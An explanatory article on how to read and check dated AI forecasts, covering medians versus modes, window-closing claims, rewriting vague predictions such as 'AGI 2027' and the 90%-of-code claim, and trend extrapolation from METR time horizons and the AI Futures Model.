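# Judging AI forecasts with deadlines, and claims that a window closes for good by a given year

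## What a forecast with a deadline says

Company heads, researchers and forecasting groups predict that artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some level of ability by a given year, such as 2027 or 2050, and others warn that people have only a few years left to steer it. A deadline forecast is a prediction that a stated event, called the milestone, will or will not happen by a stated date. Officials, investors and people choosing careers rely on such forecasts, yet the published dates are decades apart. Part of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it arises because forecasters give dates for different events or report different features of the same set of beliefs.

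In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on behalf of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. Earlier, in spring 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, members of the public and people with excellent forecasting records, asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported the experts' median date as 2050. A median date is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

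The two groups forecast different events. Lifland and colleagues' milestone concerns a single job. It is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than keep the world's best human team and have no AI. LEAP's AGI covers office work in general. It is a system on sale to customers that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel forecast when more than half of its members would agree that such a system exists, rather than when it would arrive. That vote serves as the question's resolution criteria, the rules set in advance for judging whether a forecast was right.

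Each date also hangs on a condition. The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The 2050 date assumes that the panel's majority will come to agree at some point before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. So 2050 is not the year by which these experts gave AGI even odds. Half of 80% is 40%, and the overall chance reaches 50% only somewhere between 2050 and 2065, the year the experts gave for a 75% chance under the same condition. (Multiplying the middle answers to two separate questions is rough, but the direction is clear.)

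The answers also express different things. "Likely in 2027" gives a loose probability for a fixed year, while "2050" is the year by which a fixed probability is reached. The panel answered in April and May, months before METR, which measures AI abilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues called that estimate the biggest single reason for their new dates.

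Even after allowing for all this, the forecasts differ by more than their definitions can explain. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That requires more ability than LEAP's definition of AGI, though it leaves out LEAP's requirements about price and sale. The LEAP experts' figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

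In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of the field as a whole. They treat AGI as a family of related concepts and trace much of the apparent disagreement to definitions. In one large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. For machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply, which sounds like nearly the same thing, it was 2116. But Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

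### One set of beliefs, several dates

A forecaster who has thought about when a milestone will be reached usually considers many years possible, some more likely than others. The table gives an invented example of such a forecast, made at the end of 2026.

| Year | Chance that the milestone arrives in that period | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
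| 2028 | 16% | 26% |
| 2029 | 13% | 39% |
| 2030 | 11% | 50% |
| 2031 | 8% | 58% |
| 2032 | 6% | 64% |
| 2033–2040 | 16% (2% a year) | 80% |
| 2041–2060 | 10% (0.5% a year) | 90% |
| After 2060, or never | 10% | – |

The middle column is a probability distribution, which divides 100% among all the possibilities, including "never". The right-hand column is the cumulative probability, a running total that never falls. Her median date is the end of 2030, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%. Her most likely year, or mode, is 2028, which has the largest share of any single year, but she gives only a 26% chance that the milestone will have arrived by the end of that year. Her 80% range, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2060.

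The mode comes before the median here because the milestone cannot arrive earlier than today but can arrive very late, which gives the distribution a steep front and a long tail. The same reasoning applies to most AI forecasts. The tail also explains why forecasters seldom give an average date. The last row includes the possibility that the milestone never arrives, which cannot be averaged with a year such as 2028.

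Asked for a date, this forecaster could truthfully answer that it might come next year, that 2028 is the likeliest year, that there is an even chance of it by 2030, or that it will probably have come by 2040. A journalist who heard those answers from four people would report a dispute, even if they all agreed. Words like "could" and "may" add to the confusion because they fit almost any probability. The headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) says superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year", which fits a 10% chance as well as a 60% chance. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) passed on a warning from people in the industry that AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. That warning would be grave even if they meant a 1% chance, but a 50% chance would be a very different claim.

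Confusion between mode and median has already produced misleading news. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. When the group began drafting it in January 2024, 2027 was the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. By publication in April 2025 his median had moved to 2028, and 2027 was only the group's most likely year, or mode, as they explained in a note added that November. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers then compared the old mode with newer figures of another kind, including Kokotajlo's new median of December 2030. Counting a bare year as its midpoint, that comparison makes his forecast appear to have slipped by about three and a half years, when his median had slipped by about two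 and a half.

His full distribution was much wider than either number suggests. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026), an essay on planning when the dates are so uncertain, gives his March 2026 forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode was 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then, the median was 2030, and the 80% range ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also divided the distribution by US presidential term, which gave 28% for the current term, 35% for the next and 13% for the one after that. The most likely year was therefore in the current term, even though the next term was more likely overall. This can happen because a mode, unlike a median, depends on how wide the forecaster makes the intervals.

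Ord would rather not give people a single year, because most take a named year "as the moment they are allowed to start complaining". He expected some of that when 2027 arrived. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reworked the 2023 survey of AI researchers and likewise advised against reducing it to a median. He proposed giving two points on the distribution instead, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 that machines could take over all tasks or occupations. This adds only one number and keeps most of what the experts believe. When a reader asked how to explain such things to friends with no statistics, Ord suggested telling them that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040.

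These numbers may still be unreliable. Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past, but there is no base rate for a machine that can do everything people do because none has existed. Given many forecasts, one can check whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen. Sarma and colleagues judged that the field still has too few settled forecasts for that test.

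### An arrival date and a closing window

"AI will automate AI research by 2030" is an arrival forecast. "After 2030 it will be too late to change course" is a window claim, meaning that after a given date people can no longer change an outcome, or would find it prohibitively difficult. The two often appear in the same paragraph with the same year, and a reader can easily take evidence for the first as evidence for the second.

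A window claim combines an arrival forecast with a claim that nobody can undo the event once it has happened. The forecaster in the table gives her milestone a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. Suppose she also thinks there is a 40% chance that its effects will be impossible to reverse from the day it arrives, and suppose nothing else could close the window. Her chance that the window has closed by the end of 2030 is then 40% of 50%, or 20%. Someone who quotes her median as humanity's deadline more than doubles that probability.

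The window can also close before the milestone arrives. Suppose a treaty takes three years to negotiate and works only if it is in force before the milestone. The table gives an even chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2030, so negotiators who start at the end of 2027 have an even chance of finishing too late. Yet the chance that the milestone has arrived by the end of 2027 is only 10%. If the treaty were the only remedy and the effects were irreversible, the end of 2027 might already be past the negotiators' point of no return, the time after which a named group can no longer make a significant difference to the outcome. Other groups with quicker remedies would have longer.

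In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists different things people may mean by a timeline. They include the time until an AI system has some capability, until it has some impact on the physical world, until human decisions can no longer change how things play out, and until AIs are visibly in charge. For 2027, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher at under 50%, "but not so far under", whereas he called it realistic but unlikely that humanity would pass the full point of no return.

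Even careful people sometimes treat a date for the point of no return as a date for AGI. The AI Futures Project's record of Kokotajlo's past AGI medians lists 2030 for November 2020. That entry is based on a statement in which he gave about a 50% chance that "the point of no return will happen by 2030". This is also his median for AGI only if AGI and the point of no return come at the same time. If he expected the point of no return some years before AGI, his median for AGI at the time was later than 2030.

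Ord deliberately uses one date for both an AI milestone and the deadline for solving alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. By "transformative AI" he means, loosely, AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median for it is 2038, which Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, describes as the deadline for alignment. A reader of Ord's essay objected that nobody will be able to tell when AI "could take over", and that people will argue about it for years. Ord granted that the definition is vague, but answered that with a crisp milestone, such as AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, the forecaster still has to work out how that date relates to the date by which alignment has to be solved. Both have a point. Ord's milestone is nearer to what a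 planner wants to know, but its definition includes a judgement about what can be undone, and a reader who disputes that judgement may not notice it. With the crisp milestone, the forecaster has to make that judgement explicitly, as a separate step.

### Who gives the dates, and what people do with them

The leaders of AI laboratories give some of the earliest dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Ord quotes two statements that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a month apart in early 2025. In the first, Amodei said AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was "most likely" to come in 2026 or 2027. In the second, he said something comparable was possible by then and almost certain by 2030. The statements are compatible, because the first is close to a single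 most likely date and the second gives the late end of a range, but someone who heard only the first would plan differently from someone who heard only the second. Outside researchers dispute such dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%. Its author had to supply a definition of powerful AI because Anthropic's was not precise enough to test.

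Forecasting groups tend to state their questions more exactly. For instance, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Investors seldom publish probability distributions, but Sarma and colleagues treat investors' spending as an informed bet on the pace of AI.

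Some forecasters also campaign. Lifland and colleagues immediately followed their 2027 date with a call for the industry to pause or greatly slow the development of the most advanced AI. Their argument also relies on the premises that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. Someone could accept the date but reject those premises, or still want the pause while thinking the date is ten years too early.

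For many decisions, one point on the distribution is enough. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect on the world, including planning, writing and publishing. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so a new book keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have. This calculation doesn't use his median of 2038. Officials have a harder problem because they need to know how a policy would change the forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can't learn much about this from a 20% chance of some event, and they recommend asking forecasters how the dates would move under different policies.

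## Rewriting a dated claim so that it can be checked

Most public claims about AI that give a year leave out something a judge would need. Making such a claim checkable means naming the milestone, setting a measurable threshold, fixing the date, attaching a probability, stating any conditions, and saying who will judge the result and on what evidence. The probability comes after the first three because it means nothing until the forecaster has defined the event. All of these details must be settled before anyone knows the outcome. Otherwise the forecaster or a critic can pick whichever reading gives the verdict they want.

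### "AGI 2027"

The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field. Each edition makes predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Benaich launched the latest edition on 8 October (*The State of AI Report 2026*, 2026). One of its nine predictions reads, in full, "AGI 2027" (State of AI Report, *AI predictions for 2027*, 2026). *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean blog post on whether anyone will be able to grade this prediction, points out that it gives no definition.

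Benaich's team graded the ten predictions from the year before as two hits, five partial hits and three misses, and the reasons for the grades show how a missing part can make a prediction harder to grade. One prediction was that AI agents would make a "meaningful" scientific discovery from start to finish. It was graded a partial hit because people disagreed about how significant the reported discoveries were. Another was that opposition to data centres would sway certain US elections in 2026. The team graded it in October, a month before the midterms, and also called it a partial hit. A third was that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI shopping agents while advertising by such agents reached $5 billion. The team could grade this one a clear miss because it gave definite numbers.

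Even a precise threshold has to be applied strictly. The 2021 edition predicted that small models would match the record on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, with a tenth of the record-holder's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model cited as proof scored 89.53%, below the record of 90.88%, and had about a fifth of the parameters. It missed both thresholds, but the prediction was still counted as correct. According to Lee, the 2026 edition is stricter and grades a prediction with several conditions on all of them, not just the easiest.

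"AGI 2027" lacks nearly everything on the list. Even the date is ambiguous, since it could mean the end of 2027 or the autumn, when the next edition comes out. Here are three checkable versions. The second uses the LEAP panel's definition of AGI, and the details of the other two are invented.

1. By 31 December 2027, an AI system, released or not, completes at least 90% of a fixed set of computer-based tasks from 50 occupations, at least as well as the median professional. An independent testing organisation chooses the tasks in advance and grades the work blind.
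2. By 31 December 2027, a system that meets LEAP's definition, including its limit on cost, is on sale. More than half of LEAP's experts agree in the panel's first survey of 2028.
3. By 31 December 2027, AI does more than half of the computer-based work that US employees did in 2026. A government survey of employers supplies the figure.

Suppose that at the end of 2027 one company has an unreleased system that passes the test in the first version, but running it costs far more than hiring people. Then only the first version is true. If instead no system scores above 80% on that test, but cheap agents have taken over most routine office work, only the third version is true. A forecaster could give the three versions probabilities of 40%, 10% and 5% without contradiction, and a reader who hears only "AGI 2027" can't tell which version the forecaster means.

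Claims that something will not happen by a given date need the same rewriting. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, began his predictions for 2026 by claiming that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. If the first of the two situations described above came about, Benaich could cite the test result, Marcus could cite the absence of any product, and both could claim to be right.

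### Ninety per cent of whose code?

Dario Amodei's best-known short-range prediction looks far more precise because it has a number and a date. On 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said he thought "we'll be there in three to six months", referring to a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". That puts the deadline at about 10 September 2025. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of the code, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

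The first part of Amodei's claim, about 90% of code, is a prediction, but the second, about all code, is hardly one because it uses "may". Within days, Fortune (2025) quoted the "may" correctly in its text but dropped it in a photo caption, announcing that AI would be writing all code by the same time next year. Ten months later, another article about Amodei, in Fortune (2026), gave the window for the 90% as six to nine months.

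Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. He seemed to mean code in general, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written a little over seven months after the prediction, charitably took him to mean Anthropic's code. Its author relied partly on conversations with employees, so the figures for Anthropic below are an outsider's estimates.

| Code that counts | Share written by AI | Was it 90% by September 2025? |
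|---|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | 20–40% in most businesses other than Anthropic, as Fortune reported in January 2026 | No |
| Code merged at Anthropic, meaning added to a shared code base | About 50% in October 2025, by Redwood Research's estimate | No |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run only once | Nearer 90% than 50% in October 2025, by the same estimate | Unclear |
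| Code merged by certain teams at Anthropic | Around 90% in October 2025, by the same estimate | Probably |

That autumn, Amodei told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, he said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) lists the forecast as missed.

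Redwood Research's author reached the same verdict and, unusually, stated the rules behind it. The author counted code of the kind Anthropic's employees write or might have written, probably as measured by what they merged, and excluded code that AI systems produced during their own training. Amodei had given no probability, so the author estimated one. If Amodei thought three to six months was the likely range, his median was perhaps four and a half months, which might imply about a 65% chance within six. On that reading he was wrong but not absurdly so, and the author expected the share to reach 90% after nine to fifteen months.

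That estimate held up well. Fortune (2026) reported that in late January 2026, between ten and eleven months after the prediction, Anthropic's Boris Cherny put the AI-written share of the company's code at "pretty much 100%". He did not say how he was counting, but if the figure is even roughly right, the prediction came true at Anthropic a few months late. It failed by a wide margin as a prediction about the world's code. The delay at Anthropic fits a pattern described by Todd (2026) in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which found that AI company leaders' six-month claims tended to come true in six to eighteen months.

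Anthropic held the data needed to judge Amodei's forecast. A Redwood Research author argued that the company should publish, in an official document, the share of its code written by AI and explain how it measured that share, since Amodei had a reason to make both his prediction and the pace of AI look good. Anthropic could easily have arranged this in March 2025, but by October people were already disputing what Amodei had meant.

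### Ability, use and effect

Sarma and colleagues distinguish technical capability, deployment, and the transformation of society, three targets that AGI forecasts tend to mix up. A model may be able to do a job long before many people use it that way, and its use may spread widely before wages or employment change much. This partly explains why the 2023 survey's dates for tasks and for occupations were so far apart.

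The share of code that AI writes measures deployment. Cherny said that Claude Code and Opus 4.5 wrote all of his code, and other companies could buy both. Much of the gap between Anthropic's near-100% and the 20–40% elsewhere therefore probably came from how people worked rather than from what the models could do. A forecast of ability would need a test like the one in the first version of "AGI 2027", whose result doesn't depend on how many firms have adopted the system.

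The share of code written by AI also doesn't translate easily into an effect on productivity or jobs. Redwood Research's author guessed that engineers with 90% of their code written by AI would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. A reader objected that engineers still have to answer for the quality of what they merge, and said a gain of less than four times would be surprising. In September 2025, Amodei complained that people thought his prediction had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. He had a point, because he had said in the original interview that programmers would become more productive for as long as some parts of the work still needed them.

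### Forecasts with an escape clause

Lifland and colleagues' 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher assumes no deliberate slowdown, so it is a conditional forecast. A conditional forecast gives the chance of an event if something else is true. If that condition fails, nobody can score the forecast as right or wrong.

A conditional probability can differ a good deal from the overall one. Say a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2027 if there is no deliberate slowdown, and a 10% chance if there is one. If she thinks a slowdown has a 20% chance, her overall probability is 80% of 60% plus 20% of 10%, or 50%. A newspaper that reports 60% without the condition overstates her forecast, and the gap grows as a slowdown becomes more likely.

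Officials comparing policies need forecasts that state a condition, but the condition has to be defined as carefully as the milestone. If the forecaster doesn't say whether a deliberate slowdown includes a two-week pause at one company, or a law that delays releases but not research, she can decide after a miss that a slowdown took place. A usable version might require a law or agreement that stops the three largest developers from training more capable models for at least six months, and name someone other than the forecaster to decide whether that has happened. Phrases such as "unless progress stalls" can't be fixed, because the exception applies in exactly the cases where the forecaster was wrong.

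Lifland and colleagues' forecast applies only if there is no slowdown, but they are also campaigning for one. If they succeed, nobody will be able to test their date. They could reduce this problem by giving a second probability for the case where a slowdown happens, so that one of the two forecasts could be scored either way.

### A demand is not a forecast

A campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories, now more than 300 prominent people, urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines for AI, meaning prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. They want these prohibitions in operation by the same date, "with robust enforcement mechanisms".

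People can demand something they think very unlikely, so a headline that turned this into "experts expect AI treaty by 2026" would be wrong. Missing the date would not show that the signatories forecast badly. Signing also doesn't commit anyone to a date for AGI. Marcus signed, and so did Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superhuman AI far sooner than most experts do. Targets differ from both demands and forecasts because the people who set them usually have some control over whether they meet them. A company that aims to release a product by June has told outsiders something about its plans, but not how likely it is to succeed.

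By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement, though they had produced many statements. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States and China made a narrow deal on AI incidents. But a White House adviser also warned the Security Council that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

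Six countries and ten companies signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November that promised outside testing and ways to shut systems down. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it set no shared limits on risk, that neither the US nor China signed, and that CeSIA complained it was too weak. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's own examples of a possible red line, ended on 21 November with an agreement to continue discussions for two more years but no firm rules (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

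In late November, Presidents Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans should stay in charge of military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), so it meets neither of the signatories' requirements, operation and enforcement. A lenient judge might still point to it because it resembles a red line.

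The campaign's website also describes a more modest goal for the end of 2026. Either someone would initiate a General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would start negotiating a binding treaty. Neither seems to have happened by late September. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which CeSIA and The Future Society also signed, recalled the deadline, welcomed the leaders' call and urged governments to open negotiations "now". Two months later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made a new demand, asking countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, that is, by late 2027, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported.

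To turn a demand into a forecast, someone has to say how likely governments are to meet it. The State of AI Report's 2023 edition came close when it predicted only limited progress on global AI governance, beyond high-level voluntary commitments, over the following year. It gave no probability, but it said what its authors expected governments to do, and the next edition graded the prediction a hit.

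The signatories make one claim about the future that could turn out false when they urge governments to act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". The organisers explain the 2026 deadline by saying that waiting longer could leave less room to intervene, and they cite experts' median forecast of 2027 for AI that can copy itself across the internet unaided. These are reasons to hurry, but they don't show that an agreement in 2027 would come too late. Missing the 31 December deadline wouldn't show that either.

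## Working out a date from trends and models

Once forecasters have defined a milestone precisely, they most often date it by extending a trend. They pick a measure of AI ability, estimate how fast it has been growing, decide what level would amount to the milestone, and calculate when the trend will reach that level. The arithmetic is easy. Nearly all the disagreement comes from the choices that go into it, and the choice of level usually has the least evidence behind it.

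### One trend, worked through

Many forecasters start from METR's time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this is calculated. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and uses the average time of their successful attempts as the task's length. It then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50% or 80%. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results.

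A three-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works alone, which is usually much shorter. METR's human testers are more like new hires who have never seen the project, so a model with that horizon can't do everything an experienced employee does in three hours. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

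In May 2026 the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026). Suppose the milestone is an 80% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. That is about 54 times as long, so the horizon has to double 5.75 times (the base-2 logarithm of 54). The date is then May 2026 plus 5.75 times the doubling time.

METR's first estimate of the doubling time, in 2025, was seven months. Growth since 2024 has been faster, and in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate from 5.5 months to 4. The table shows when each rate would reach three possible thresholds.

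| 80% horizon that counts as the milestone | Doublings needed | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | January 2030 | September 2032 |

One measurement has produced six dates spread over more than four years, and no experiment can determine which row the forecaster should use. In the same update, Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought necessary for fully automated coding from three years to one because another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. The change may well have been sensible, but it was a judgement, and at four months per doubling it brings the date forward by about six months.

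The date also depends on the success rate the forecaster requires. Mythos had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. If that horizon doubles every four months, it will reach a working month around the middle of 2027. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the same date for month-long tasks. A forecaster who accepts a 50% success rate therefore gets a date nine or ten months earlier than one who requires 80%.

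### How good the measurements are

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its task set at the time had too few long tasks. The problem had appeared even before Mythos. METR's Ajeya Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, a difference that shifts the final date by about 15 months even at the faster rate.

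The growth rate looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis without treating the human completion times as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. In the example above, a 10% change in doubling time would shift the April 2028 date by about two months, and a 2.3-fold error in the horizons would shift it by about five. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR happened to give its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the growth rate could be wrong as well.

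Equal multiples of task length may also not be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A growth rate fitted partly to models' progress through this easier range may be too fast for longer tasks.

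Others expect the trend to accelerate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the usual reason, which is that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should need little more to manage several months. METR found in 2025 that steady doubling fitted the data much better than a curve that shoots up towards infinity. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well several curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability. It attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anyone extending a trend has to judge whether to expect another such change, because past data can't settle the question.

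METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to MIT Technology Review's account of the update, relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work called for judgement. Asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff thought useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend in checkable coding tasks could therefore reach any threshold in the table while AI still chose its research projects badly.

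### The AI Futures Model

A simple extrapolation assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue at the same pace. The AI Futures Model, which Lifland and colleagues use for their forecasts, lets the pace change as AI takes over more of the research.

The model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company trains with twice as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, its effective compute grows sixfold. In the model, an automated coder arrives at some level of effective compute. This is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Better AI speeds up coding and research, which improves the algorithms faster and raises effective compute sooner. But experiments still need computing power, and good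 ideas become harder to find. In August 2026 the group also allowed for the time it takes to train a new AI before its improvements can be used, which made a very rapid takeoff less likely in its forecasts.

To get a date, the forecaster has to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The group originally used METR's time horizon for this. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two alternative "anchors", one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

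They prefer the coding speed-up and explain it with a simpler model that needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo used a present speed-up of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20x for an automated coder. A speed-up of 1x means no help, so the model tracks the gain above 1. That gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives May 2028.

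The choice of threshold affects the date less here than it did with the time horizon. The full model's median requirement is 32x, and using that instead of 20x delays the date only to September 2028. The starting point matters more. The same calculation gives spring 2030 if programmers were getting a speed-up of only 1.04x in August, and September 2027 if they were already getting 4x.

The lower of those two figures comes from METR's trials with software developers. In early 2025, AI made their tasks take 19% longer, and a later trial found speed-ups of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR (2026) considered the later data only very weak evidence of how much had changed. Developers who expected to benefit most from AI were less willing to take part, METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. Kokotajlo therefore treated 1.04x as roughly a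 lower bound.

The 4x figure is the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question the employees had answered and how long they had spent on it. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, had already found that a staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up. The five-month doubling time also starts from these surveys. Anthropic's employees had reported an increase from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Correcting for an unusually strong model raised this to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who thought growth was slower.

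Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that researchers' output had more than doubled under every standard economic model he tried. The result holds only if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with it.

Revenue data are more reliable than employees' estimates of hours saved, but revenue is less closely tied to the milestone. Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. To get a date from that trend, a forecaster still has to estimate how much an AI company would earn by the time it had an automated coder, and revenue depends on prices and competitors as well as on what the AI can do.

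All three anchors gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. They aren't independent checks, though, because the same people chose the thresholds and all three trends follow the same few years of progress. The group's forecasts, which assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, show how much is left to judgement. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

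### The November 2026 revision

Less than three months later the group changed its dates, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Their main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests into one number. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), Anthropic's best score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards.

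Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put Anthropic's new rate of improvement at 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

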